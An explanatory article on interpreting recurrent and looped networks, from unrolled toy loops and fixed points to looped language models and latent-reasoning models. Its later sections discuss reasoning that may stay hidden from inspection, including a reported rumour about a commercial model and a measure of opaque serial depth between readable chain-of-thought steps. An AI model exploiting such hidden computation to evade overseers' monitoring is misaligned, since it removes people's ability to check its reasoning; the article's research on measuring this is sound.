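Recurrent networks reuse the same neurons at successive steps, so they spread a computation over time as well as over many neurons. Automated circuit searches and attribution graphs need a network without loops, so researchers rewrite a recurrent network's loop as a stack of layers before applying them. The stack gives exactly the same results as the loop, so recurrence can seem like another form of depth.

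### Unrolling a loop

Take a single unit whose new value is half its old value plus an input:

h′ = 0.5h + x

If the unit starts at 0 and x is always 1, its values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. To unroll the first three steps, we write three layers that each compute 0.5h + 1 and pass the result to the next. The third layer outputs 1.75, as the loop does after three steps. In the same way, running any recurrent network for T steps gives the same output as a feedforward network made of T copies of it with identical, or "tied", weights.

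Attribution works on the unrolled network without any changes. The input to the last copy adds 1 to the output, the input to the copy before it adds 0.5, and the input to the first of three copies adds 0.25. For T copies, the credits are powers of one half:

output = 1 + ½ + ¼ + … + (½)ᵀ⁻¹ = 2 − (½)ᵀ⁻¹

These scores are correct and show that recent inputs matter most. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) unroll looped language models in the same way to use a lens designed for ordinary transformers.

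State-space models such as Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, contain loops much like this one. Each layer keeps some numbers as its state and updates them at every token:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

The model computes aₜ and bₜ from the current token. If we hold them fixed, an earlier token *s* contributes bₛxₛ, multiplied by all the *a*'s in between, to the state at *t*. Holding them fixed has the same weakness as freezing attention in an attribution graph, because it leaves out how the tokens determine the *a*'s and *b*'s. The layers of a state-space model also add to a residual stream, so researchers can fit probes and lenses to them as they would to a transformer. But the state passed from token to token isn't part of that stream, so a lens on the stream misses what the state holds until a layer reads it out.

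### What unrolling leaves out

The toy loop has a fixed point at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The fixed point is stable because each step halves any disturbance. If the unit is at 2 + d, its next value is 0.5(2 + d) + 1 = 2 + d/2. This stability explains why the loop ends up near 2 from any starting value. No single copy in the unrolled network can explain it, because each copy runs once and passes its result to the next, and the value stays at 2 only if the next copy applies the same update.

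A stack of three different layers, which add 1, 0.5 and 0.25, can produce the same values as the loop. Starting from 0, both give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so nobody could tell them apart by reading their activations on this run. Telling them apart requires changing the state and observing the values that follow. Starting from 4, the loop gives 3, 2.5 and 2.25, while the stack gives 5, 5.5 and 5.75.

Unrolling also hides that the copies are all the same unit. Removing the carried-over term, 0.5h, from one copy at a time lowers the three-step network's output by 0 for the first copy, 0.25 for the second and 0.75 for the third, a total of 1. Removing the term from the actual unit removes it from all three copies at once, and the output falls by only 0.75. Analyzing the copies as separate parts therefore gives correct results for a network with three separate units, but not for the recurrent network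 being studied.

We can also learn little about thirty steps from an analysis of three. If the weight were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the output after three steps would be 2.71 instead of 1.75, but the loop would eventually settle at 10 instead of 2. With a weight of 1, it would never settle.

### Could a stack of layers be a loop in disguise?

If every loop is equivalent to a stack with tied layers, some trained stacks might in effect be loops, even though nothing forced their layers to be alike. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happens in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a "class" token to gather information about the whole image.

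The block-recurrent hypothesis began with a comparison of each token's vector at one layer with its vector at every other layer. In a range of models, the layers fell into a few consecutive groups, with high similarity within each group and lower similarity between groups. The hypothesis is that a model with L layers can be rewritten using far fewer than L distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. The rewritten model has to reproduce the original's activations after every layer and its final output, using about as much computation.

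A max-cut algorithm divided the layers into groups, or phases. It scores each possible phase by the average similarity among its layers and finds the boundaries that give the highest total. For the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, the best division into two phases was layers 1 to 7 and layers 8 to 12. The best division into three split the second of these phases after layer 10.

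They then trained one block per phase to imitate the original model. At first, each block's input came partly from the original's true activations. Later, each block used only its own previous outputs, so it learned to handle its own errors. Finally, they joined the blocks and trained them together. They tested the combined model with linear probes on its outputs.

| Model | Accuracy at naming objects (%) | Score at labelling image regions |
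|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 12 layers | 84.5 | 47.5 |
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9 | 44.6 |

Two blocks recovered 96 percent of DINOv2's accuracy at naming objects, and three recovered 98 percent. Two blocks recovered only about 83 percent of its score at labelling regions, and even four did worse than the smaller DINOv2 on that task.

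These results show that a loop can closely imitate DINOv2, but not that DINOv2 works like a loop. When both start from 0, the loop 0.5h + 1 reproduces every activation of the stack that adds 1, 0.5 and 0.25, yet the two respond differently to a disturbance. Each of the substitute's blocks also receives a signal indicating which layer it is imitating, so it doesn't perform exactly the same computation each time. In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that their substitutes matched the activations of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. A good match can therefore come from the architecture, even if the network hasn't learned a repeated procedure.

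A layer-swapping test gives more direct evidence because it uses the original DINOv2. Replacing up to three layers with another layer from the same phase preserved accuracy, while using a layer from a different phase made the model collapse, so layers within a phase are similar enough to substitute for one another. But part of the contrast may have simpler explanations. A layer that changes the stream only slightly is easy to replace, and skipping it might do as little harm. The vectors in these models also grow with depth, so a late layer moved to an early position may add too much to the stream.

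In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) argue that recurrence is too specific an interpretation. When each layer makes a small change to the residual stream, neighbouring layers will have similar activations whatever the layers compute. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.995. It would be the same if the layer added (0, −1). The groups that the max-cut algorithm finds could therefore consist of independent layers that each make a small change.

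To support this, they replaced each phase with a single new layer that runs once. Each new layer started with the weights of one of the phase's layers or with the average of them all, whichever worked best. They then trained the new layers to match the original model's activations at the end of each phase. The shortened models were about half as deep as the originals, remained competitive with them on natural images, and matched or beat them on several tasks with microscope images of tissue.

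So the intermediate steps weren't necessary to get the result, but the original network may still have been repeating itself. The toy really is a loop, yet one layer can replace three of its steps by turning *h* directly into 0.125h + 1.75. Tomar and colleagues show that the phases can be compressed, as Jacobs and colleagues did in a different way, but neither kind of substitute establishes how the original network computes.

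### Building the loop in from the start

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network that is known to be a loop. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers that apply one block 12 or 24 times and compared them with ordinary ones of the same width that used the same amount of computation.

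| Width of the residual stream | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Single-block accuracy (%) | Parameters, ordinary and single-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 22.0 and 2.5 million |
| 768 | 78.9 | 77.9 | 86.6 and 8.6 million |
| 1,024 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 304.3 and 14.6 million |

At the two larger widths, the loop lost at most one percentage point. At the smallest width, it lost ten, and adding steps or attention heads did not close the gap. A wide vision transformer can therefore do much of what it does without separate weights for every layer, but a narrow one seems to need them.

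The same weights can compute different things at different steps. Byra and colleagues generated images that strongly activate particular neurons. For the same neurons, these images showed simple textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later steps. Attention picked out the object best around the middle of the run, while accuracy at naming it kept rising until the end. An analyst who pooled a neuron's activations from all 12 steps might conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts, when it could have a clear role at each step.

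Unrolling helps here as long as the analyst remembers that the copies are the same part. Byra and colleagues unroll the network to calculate a separate gradient for each use of a weight matrix. They then split the matrix into fixed directions and measure how much each direction matters at each step, which reveals changes that a single importance score for each weight would average away. The important directions stayed fairly stable for the patch tokens. They changed much more for the class token, and in part of the block they reorganized markedly around steps 8 and 9.

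Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, tested a design between a loop and a stack. Their block uses the same attention weights at every step, but its MLP is a weighted average of a few stored MLPs, and the weighting depends on the step's depth. With four stored MLPs, the medium-sized model reached 83.0 percent accuracy, against 82.8 for an ordinary one. The small model reached 78.2 percent, against 79.9 for an ordinary one and 70.6 for a purely tied block. The small model's gain over the tied block suggests that some of the computation depends on depth.

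In this design, whether the model is a loop or a stack is also partly a matter of how it is stored. Once the number of steps is fixed, an engineer can compute each step's averaged MLP in advance and save the model as an ordinary stack with the same outputs. The saved stack runs at only one depth. Bulat and colleagues trained the compact version with randomly skipped steps so that it could also run at other depths.

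### Do language models use more layers for harder problems?

A loop can run longer on a harder problem, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A transformer could still behave a little like a loop by finishing easy problems in its early layers and using later layers only for harder problems. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in open language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

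In 2025, Csordás and colleagues reported that the second half of a model's layers adds much less to the residual stream than the first half, and that models don't seem to use later layers to combine intermediate results. Hu and colleagues, also in 2025, found no systematic link between a task's difficulty and the depth a model uses. But both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide a difference in depth use at the token where the model does the reasoning.

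Curth and colleagues instead used short family stories with one-word answers. In an easy one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and Elizabeth is therefore Michael's…, which the model should complete with "daughter". Harder stories chain up to ten relationships. The researchers used the logit lens to see when the answer became readable, and activation patching to see when information about a relationship reached the final token.

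In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, answers to the easier stories appeared several layers earlier than answers to the harder ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference. Patching showed that models generally used more layers to gather information for longer chains. This pattern was clearer in models trained further on the task, especially when the training wasn't designed to preserve their general language ability. So pretrained models adapt how many layers they use to some extent, and further training can increase this. But a stack of entirely different layers could do the same, so the result isn't evidence that the layers repeat a procedure.

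More layers didn't always help. On ten-step stories, the lens showed the right answer in up to half of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but in only 10 percent at the last layer. The model often output an underscore instead, perhaps because it was trained on a different format.

### Finding the fixed points of a network

For networks that are certainly recurrent, researchers have a method that studies the loop itself. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treat the activations of the whole network as one point *x*, and describe how that point moves:

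speed and direction of x = F(x)

A fixed point is a place where F(x) = 0. To find such places, they define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

and use a computer to search for values of *x* that make *q* as small as possible. Since *q* is never negative, it is zero only at a fixed point. The searches start from many states that the network passes through during its task. Some end at places where the network moves very slowly without stopping, and these "slow points" can be informative too.

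Close to a fixed point, the movement is almost linear, so a matrix of slopes describes it. For example, a single unit with F(x) = x − x³ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, and the slope of F is 1 − 3x². At −1 and 1 the slope is −2, so a small disturbance dies away. At 0 it is +1, so a disturbance grows until the unit reaches −1 or 1. The unit can therefore store one bit, and 0 is the boundary between the two stable states. In a large network, a fixed point can be stable in most directions and unstable in a few, which makes it a saddle.

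Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief pulse on one of three inputs sets the matching bit to +1 or −1, and the network has to hold that value until the next pulse on that input. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, which lay between the stable points. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

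They tested the role of these saddles by changing the size of a pulse. As they made it larger, the network came closer to a saddle before returning to its old memory, until a slightly larger pulse sent it past the saddle to the new one. This explains how the network keeps and switches memories without assigning the job to particular units. An attribution method could unroll the same network and correctly trace a stored bit back to the pulse that set it, but its scores wouldn't show that the memory recovers from small disturbances.

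The method can also work when a network never comes to rest. Another network, with 200 units, produced waves at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, Sussillo and Barak found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the cycle, and the slopes around that point predicted the wave's frequency well.

Applying these ideas to an ordinary stack takes more care. Jacobs and colleagues report that DINOv2's token vectors converge on their final directions as depth increases. But they measure convergence by similarity to the last layer, which has to reach 1 at the last layer in any network. In a more informative test, they gave tokens a small push, and on average a token's path bent back towards its original course, as it would near a stable fixed point. For the class token, though, a push in the later layers changed the final direction more than an early one did. A stack has no further steps to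 run after its last layer, so nobody can check whether its vectors would have stayed where they ended up.

### A network that plans

Circuit-style analysis has also worked on a recurrent network with a much harder task, the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network that researchers have studied most has three layers and runs them three times for every move, with its state carrying over from one move to the next. Its designers gave it no planning procedure, and it learned only from rewards.

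Two groups first examined the Sokoban network with linear probes. One of them, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a probe could predict where boxes would go up to 50 moves ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Changing the activations along the probe's directions also changed how the network pushed the boxes, so the plan affected the network's behavior.

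Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the plan as it formed. It grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. In one example, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Probes could predict which way a box would leave a square from the activations at that square alone, so the network represented the plan square by square.

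Extra time improved the network's plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it process the opening position six more times before its first move, its success rate rose by 4.7 percent. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 extra steps. The network had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before making a push, and its plans changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. An analysis of only the nine layer applications behind a single move would miss these effects of extra time.

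The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several plans at once and chose between them, though its authors had low confidence in this negative result. They had searched for a number representing the value of each plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the weights instead and found that the network does choose between plans.

The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid covering the board. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. The weights between these channels extend a path by one square at a time. The values are negative at walls and other obstacles, and the same weights carry these negative values back along the path, erasing it so that another route can replace it.

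If two routes leave the same square, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins, much as competing acts do in McCulloch's nets. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The comparison the earlier study had looked for was in these connections, and no separate number represented it.

Their ablation was also suited to a loop. They erased what a channel carried over from the previous step and let it recompute its value from the current position. This separates the effect of the carried-over information from that of the new computation, which an ordinary ablation can't do because it deletes the whole channel. Erasing the carried-over values in the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing them in the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent, and in a random 37 of the path channels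 by 41.3 percent.

The network's preference for short routes comes from the loop, rather than from giving longer routes a lower value, as we might expect from Sokoban's small penalty for each move. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a shorter path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. They also found that strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

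This network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its grid-like layout makes a plan unusually easy to see, but 21 of its channels still could not be clearly labeled. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so they weren't specific to one training run.

### Two warnings from neuroscience

Neuroscientists usually can't read a brain's connections directly, so they often infer them from activity. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) showed that when loops are strong, the activity of many neurons is highly correlated, and the usual methods find connections where none exist. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) adds that this bias remains however much data researchers collect, even if they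 record every neuron.

The trouble arises when the statistical model doesn't match how the network works, a mismatch that Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls inevitable in practice. Suppose neuron B drives both A and C, each responds with the square of B's activity, and A and C aren't connected. A researcher who assumes all effects are linear will find that A predicts C perfectly and that B adds nothing. More data won't remove the false connection from A to C. This example has no loop, but a strong loop makes such errors more likely because it leaves many neurons correlated. This is another reason to be cautious about the closed loops that Findling and colleagues inferred from recordings of the mouse brain.

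As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the network's activity and recording it while it is still far from its usual state. The toy loop shows why this might help. Once the loop has settled at 2, its value never changes, so the data fit 0.5h + 1 and 0.9h + 0.2 equally well. If we push the value down to 0, the first rule gives 1 at the next step and the second gives 0.2.

The other warning concerns unrecorded neurons. Researchers often train an artificial recurrent network to reproduce brain recordings and then study its fixed points. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that this can produce false attractors, meaning stable states that the real circuit doesn't have. In their workshop abstract, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained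 RNNs*, they note that even recordings of tens of thousands of neurons cover only a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits.

For example, suppose ten hidden neurons pass a pulse down a line, one neuron per tick, and a visible neuron adds up their activity. The visible neuron stays at 1 for ten ticks and then drops to 0. If the recording covers only eight of those ticks, the loop y′ = 0.5y + 0.5 fits it perfectly. That loop has a stable fixed point at 1, so it would hold the memory of the pulse forever, but the real circuit is feedforward and loses it after ten ticks.

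Full access to an artificial network removes much of the problem. Researchers can calculate the fixed points from the network's own equations, as Sussillo and Barak did, without fitting a second network to its activity. They can also read connections from the weights instead of inferring them.

Das and Fiete's warning still applies when researchers infer a mechanism from activations alone. According to the 2025 analysis of the Sokoban network, for example, the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan as well as to those that carried it. Using the probe for the player's movements to change the network's next action worked in 20.7 percent of cases, while changing the player's path channels directly worked in 53.2 percent. For box movements, the difference was much smaller, with 82.5 percent for the probe and 86.3 percent for the channels. The layer similarities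 behind the block-recurrent hypothesis also come from activations, so the swapping test on the original weights matters more.

Qian and colleagues' warning applies when researchers can see the whole network but model only part of it. Someone who fits a simple rule to a state-space model's residual stream but leaves out the state passed between tokens has the same problem as the person who recorded one neuron out of eleven. A feature dictionary with a large error term can also cause this problem, because the part of the activation it misses may drive the next step.

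## Do the methods work on language models that loop?

Researchers have traced fixed points and plans in recurrent networks, but those networks are small and each learned a single task. All language models also loop when they write, because each token they produce becomes part of their next input. Some also loop without producing text, by running the same layers several times for each token or by feeding a hidden vector back in as if it were a token.

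| Loop | What returns as input | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | The chosen token | Every chatbot that writes one token at a time |
| Reused layers | The activations at every token position | Open models such as Huginn, Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B |
| Hidden vectors | The last layer's vector, in place of a token | Small research models such as Coconut and CODI |

Looped models, which reuse their layers, do more computation with the same number of parameters. They are also slower, because every token must go through all the loops in order. *LoopD* (Liu, 2026) made one version of Ouro up to 5.76 times faster without changing its output.

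OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent model that may loop. Two days before its release in September 2026, The Information reported that Astra reuses layers and that this could hide some or all of its reasoning, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the design as a rumour. The detailed evidence about looped models comes from open models with at most a few billion parameters.

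### Huginn through two lenses

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two layers prepare the input, four middle layers repeat, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. The middle layers start from random numbers and receive the prepared input at the start of every loop. With 16 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Huginn uses its loops as other models use a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. They gave Huginn short sums, told it to answer immediately, and applied the logit lens and the coda lens after each layer. The coda lens runs the state through Huginn's last two layers before converting it into scores for tokens.

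For 100 questions, they recorded how highly each lens ranked Huginn's final output token. In GPT-2, the logit lens's guesses move steadily towards the final answer, but in Huginn the rank swung sharply with every loop. The logit lens ranked the answer high after most of the middle layers but much lower after the fourth, while the coda lens ranked it high only after the fourth.

The same state could look meaningless through one lens and numerical through the other. In one example, the logit lens's top tokens after the fourth layer included "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output goes to both the next loop and the final layers. An analyst using only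 one of the lenses would have concluded that the numbers disappear at some point in every loop.

To look for hidden steps, they narrowed 2,000 questions to 67 that Huginn got right and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should favour 6 in an early loop and 7 in a later one. Instead, both digits rose quickly in rank in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, though, the two swapped places at around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was re-evaluating its answer.

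Extra loops didn't help Huginn much either. Its accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems rose from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, then levelled off. When Huginn could write out its steps, it scored 24.9 percent by the stricter of two scoring rules.

These results show little sign of step-by-step hidden reasoning, but Lu and colleagues caution that the reasoning might be too subtle or too distributed for their tools to detect. Single-digit arithmetic may also be too easy for this test. If four layers are enough to work out 2 × 3 + 1, the model would compute and use the 6 within one loop rather than spend a separate loop on each step.

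### Loops that settle into a cycle

Regular swings don't have to mean that the computation keeps changing. Take a loop of two layers:

A: h → 0.5h + 3, B: h → −h

The state starts at 0. In the first pass through the loop it is 3 after A and −3 after B, in the second 1.5 and −1.5, and in the third 2.25 and −2.25. With more passes, it approaches 2 after A and −2 after B. At those values the loop as a whole is at a fixed point, since a full pass changes nothing, but the state still alternates between 2 and −2 within each pass. A lens that translated positive numbers as "yes" and negative ones as "no" would alternate between the two answers forever.

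In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found cycles like this in real models. They ran four looped models for 128 loops on school maths problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. In Huginn, a smaller model called Parcae, and a version of Llama retrofitted with a loop, each layer's output soon settled at its own fixed point. Ouro's outputs kept drifting. Huginn's swings may therefore come partly from a settled cycle, in which the four middle layers hold the same content in different forms.

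Whether a loop settles depends partly on its design. The three models that settled receive the original input again at every loop, and Ouro doesn't. In tests on untrained models, most designs were stable with this repeated input, and none were stable without it. This is partly because a residual stream normally carries over its old value with a weight of 1, so disturbances don't fade. Mixing in the input can bring that weight below 1, like the 0.5 in the toy loop.

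Blayney and colleagues also asked whether looped models do the same things in the same order as feedforward ones. One of their measures, the mixing score, is 0 when each position attends to a single token and 1 when it spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens. In an ordinary transformer, this score changes with depth in a characteristic way. Ouro repeated a profile like Llama's in every loop, although it was not built from a Llama model. Parcae's profile resembled that of a version trained with only one loop, and the loop in the retrofitted Llama repeated the middle stages of the original. Huginn's profile was unlike that of any feedforward model they knew. They attribute this to the way Huginn normalizes the residual stream at every layer.

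Existing methods therefore suit looped models better than we might expect. An analyst can often treat one loop as a small feedforward transformer and expect the next loop to be organized similarly. The trouble Lu and colleagues had with their lenses may also be atypical, because they studied Huginn, the only one of the four models that doesn't fit the pattern. But the spread of attention is a coarse measure, and two loops could have the same attention profile while computing different things.

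The pattern can also break down when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Ouro's stages drifted in the extra loops, while those of the retrofitted Llama stayed the same. To test whether stability was the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which they set the weight on the old state directly. With a weight of 0.25, the stages stayed stable for up to 128 loops. With a weight of 1, they drifted, and the model's predictions got worse outside the range it had trained on.

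Ma points out in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) that the closer a looped model's states get to fixed points, the less the path to them matters. With suitable training, the model can then generate text using only the attention data stored from its last loop, with almost no loss in accuracy. An account of such a model's early loops may explain little about its answer.

### Lenses made for loops

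When Wang and Reid unrolled Ouro and Huginn, they found that standard recording software can lose most of the data without warning. The software stores one value for each layer, so in a looped model it keeps only the value from the last loop.

Their lens, which uses the average slopes between an earlier state and a later target, also needed changes. It produced punctuation throughout the first three loops when they aimed it at Ouro's final state, but sensible words when they aimed it at the end of each loop. For a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the words included "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy", which the prompt doesn't mention, by the second. A lens can therefore find a hidden intermediate step in a looped model, but in this case only when aimed at the end of each loop.

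In Huginn, each lens worked only over the one or two loops before its target. By using several targets, Wang and Reid could follow "Tokyo" from about the second loop to the last when the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi. An intervention showed that the answer still depended on the input in later loops, so Huginn had not simply found it early and stored it. When Wang and Reid replaced the input that Huginn receives at every loop with the input from a prompt that differed by one word, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at loop 12 of 16.

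Huginn must therefore keep recomputing the answer from its input. The toy loop does the same, because its resting values depend on the constant 3 and not on its earlier states. If the 3 changes to a 6 at any point, the values move to 4 and −4. An analyst who asked only when "Tokyo" first became readable would identify the right loop but could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the later loops.

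A lens can also make an answer seem to appear all at once. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that follows chains of made-up facts linking one entity to the next. The answer typically first ranked top at loop 1 for chains of one link and at loop 4 for chains of ten, so the model didn't use one loop per link. In the loop where the answer reached the top, the gap between the top two tokens typically jumped by about 6 to 8 logits. The intermediate entities never became readable through the vocabulary.

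In a companion study, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) fitted linear probes to the states before the jump. In one version of the task, the probes identified the coming answer 10.2 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent for guessing by frequency. In another version, the figures were 5.6 and 4.8 percent. Some information about the answer is thus present before the lens shows it, but it is weak, and the probes don't show that the model uses it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also used probes and found that the quality of a candidate answer becomes easier to read from Ouro in later loops.

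### Coconut and CODI

Coconut and CODI replace written reasoning steps with hidden vectors. After reading a question, the model takes the last layer's vector at the final position and feeds it in as the next input, without choosing a token. It repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes its answer. CODI also puts each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B in both ways, with six hidden steps, and first checked whether the models needed those steps. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without any hidden steps, whereas models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98 percent of their written reasoning.

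Earlier work had proposed that Coconut uses its hidden steps to search many routes through a logic problem at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this with models that, after the same training, could either reason in hidden vectors or answer immediately. On the logic problems, the two ways of answering differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage earlier studies reported therefore probably came from the training, not from any search in the hidden steps.

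Arithmetic problems did require hidden steps. In one, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, so she spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords, 5 × 8 = 40 on sudokus and 30 + 40 = 70 in total. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted Coconut's hidden vectors into tokens, much as the logit lens does, the top token was 30 for an early vector, 40 for a later one and 70 for the last.

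To repeat this for a whole test set, they wrote a search that works backwards from the correct answer, checking whether the numbers needed for each step appear among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors. Depending on the model, the search found a complete expected solution for 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers. As a control, they searched each problem's vectors for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one only 2 to 8 percent of the time.

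These results count against the stronger version of the worry, that tools built for feedforward networks can't interpret computation in a loop. The tool here was little more than a logit lens, and the steps it found were ones a person might write down. If the models solved the problems in a completely different way, numbers such as 30 and 40 would be unlikely to appear in the right order so often.

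However, the search could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When it could take them only from the vectors, it still succeeded for 65 percent of correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, but for only 8 to 17 percent from the other three models. Their vectors mostly contained the results of calculations, not the inputs.

A search for expected solutions can't find an unexpected one. A match also doesn't prove that the model used the solution, since the vectors contained a correct solution 24 to 36 percent of the time when the model's answer was wrong. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may lead them to store their steps as recognizable tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models without such training might be harder to read.

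Another method doesn't require knowing the solution. It starts with a guess about which calculation a vector represents, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector's top number changes to match. For instance, if each crossword takes 12 minutes instead of 10, the 30 should become 36. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a complete chain of calculations for 67 percent of correct answers, even when every step had to pass three such checks. It found far fewer such chains for wrong answers.

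Results from interventions are more mixed. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed all the hidden vectors from Coconut-type models, which changed only 10.7 percent of the answers. Transplanting the vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5 percent, while transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95 percent. Nudging an early vector in the direction that most favoured the correct answer changed 24.1 percent of answers, and they conclude that the vectors play a causal role. But a nudge can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on the vector, just as editing a layer can change a model's output about a fact that the layer doesn't store.

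### The loop through text

An attribution graph explains one token, so it covers only a small part of a long written answer. Suppose a model solves Carmen's problem in writing and produces 30, then 40, then 70. The graph for 70 starts from the tokens 30 and 40, as if the user had typed them, and shows the model adding them. It can't show why the model multiplied 10 by 3 several sentences earlier.

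Researchers could make a graph for every token, or 1,000 graphs for a 1,000-token answer. Even the full set wouldn't show what would have happened if an early token had been different, because each graph holds the preceding text fixed. The program running the model often picks tokens partly at random, so the model might solve the same problem differently on the next attempt.

Other methods experiment on whole sentences instead. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, point to resampling, which Bogdan and co-workers used in 2025 to study the structure of written reasoning. In a simple version, the researcher cuts the text off just before a sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and compares the results with continuations that keep the sentence:

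effect of a sentence = share of runs reaching an answer with it − share reaching that answer without it

If 90 of 100 runs reach 70 with the sentence and 60 of 100 reach it without the sentence, the effect is 30 percentage points. Resampling can underestimate the importance of a sentence, just as ablation underestimates the importance of a part that has a backup. If the model usually writes the same step again in other words, the measured effect will be small even when the step is essential. One remedy is to count only the runs in which the new sentence means something different.

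Resampling can follow a loop through text of any length, but it doesn't reveal what happens inside the model between one token and the next. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much computation a model can do between readable steps. They treat the network as a circuit of basic operations and mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids all those points. Counting layers instead of basic operations gives a rough idea of how it varies between designs:

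| Design, with 50 layers | Longest path between readable points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 50 layers |
| All layers run four times per token | 4 × 50 = 200 layers |
| Six hidden vectors before the answer | 7 × 50 = 350 layers |
| Hidden state carried across 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 layers |

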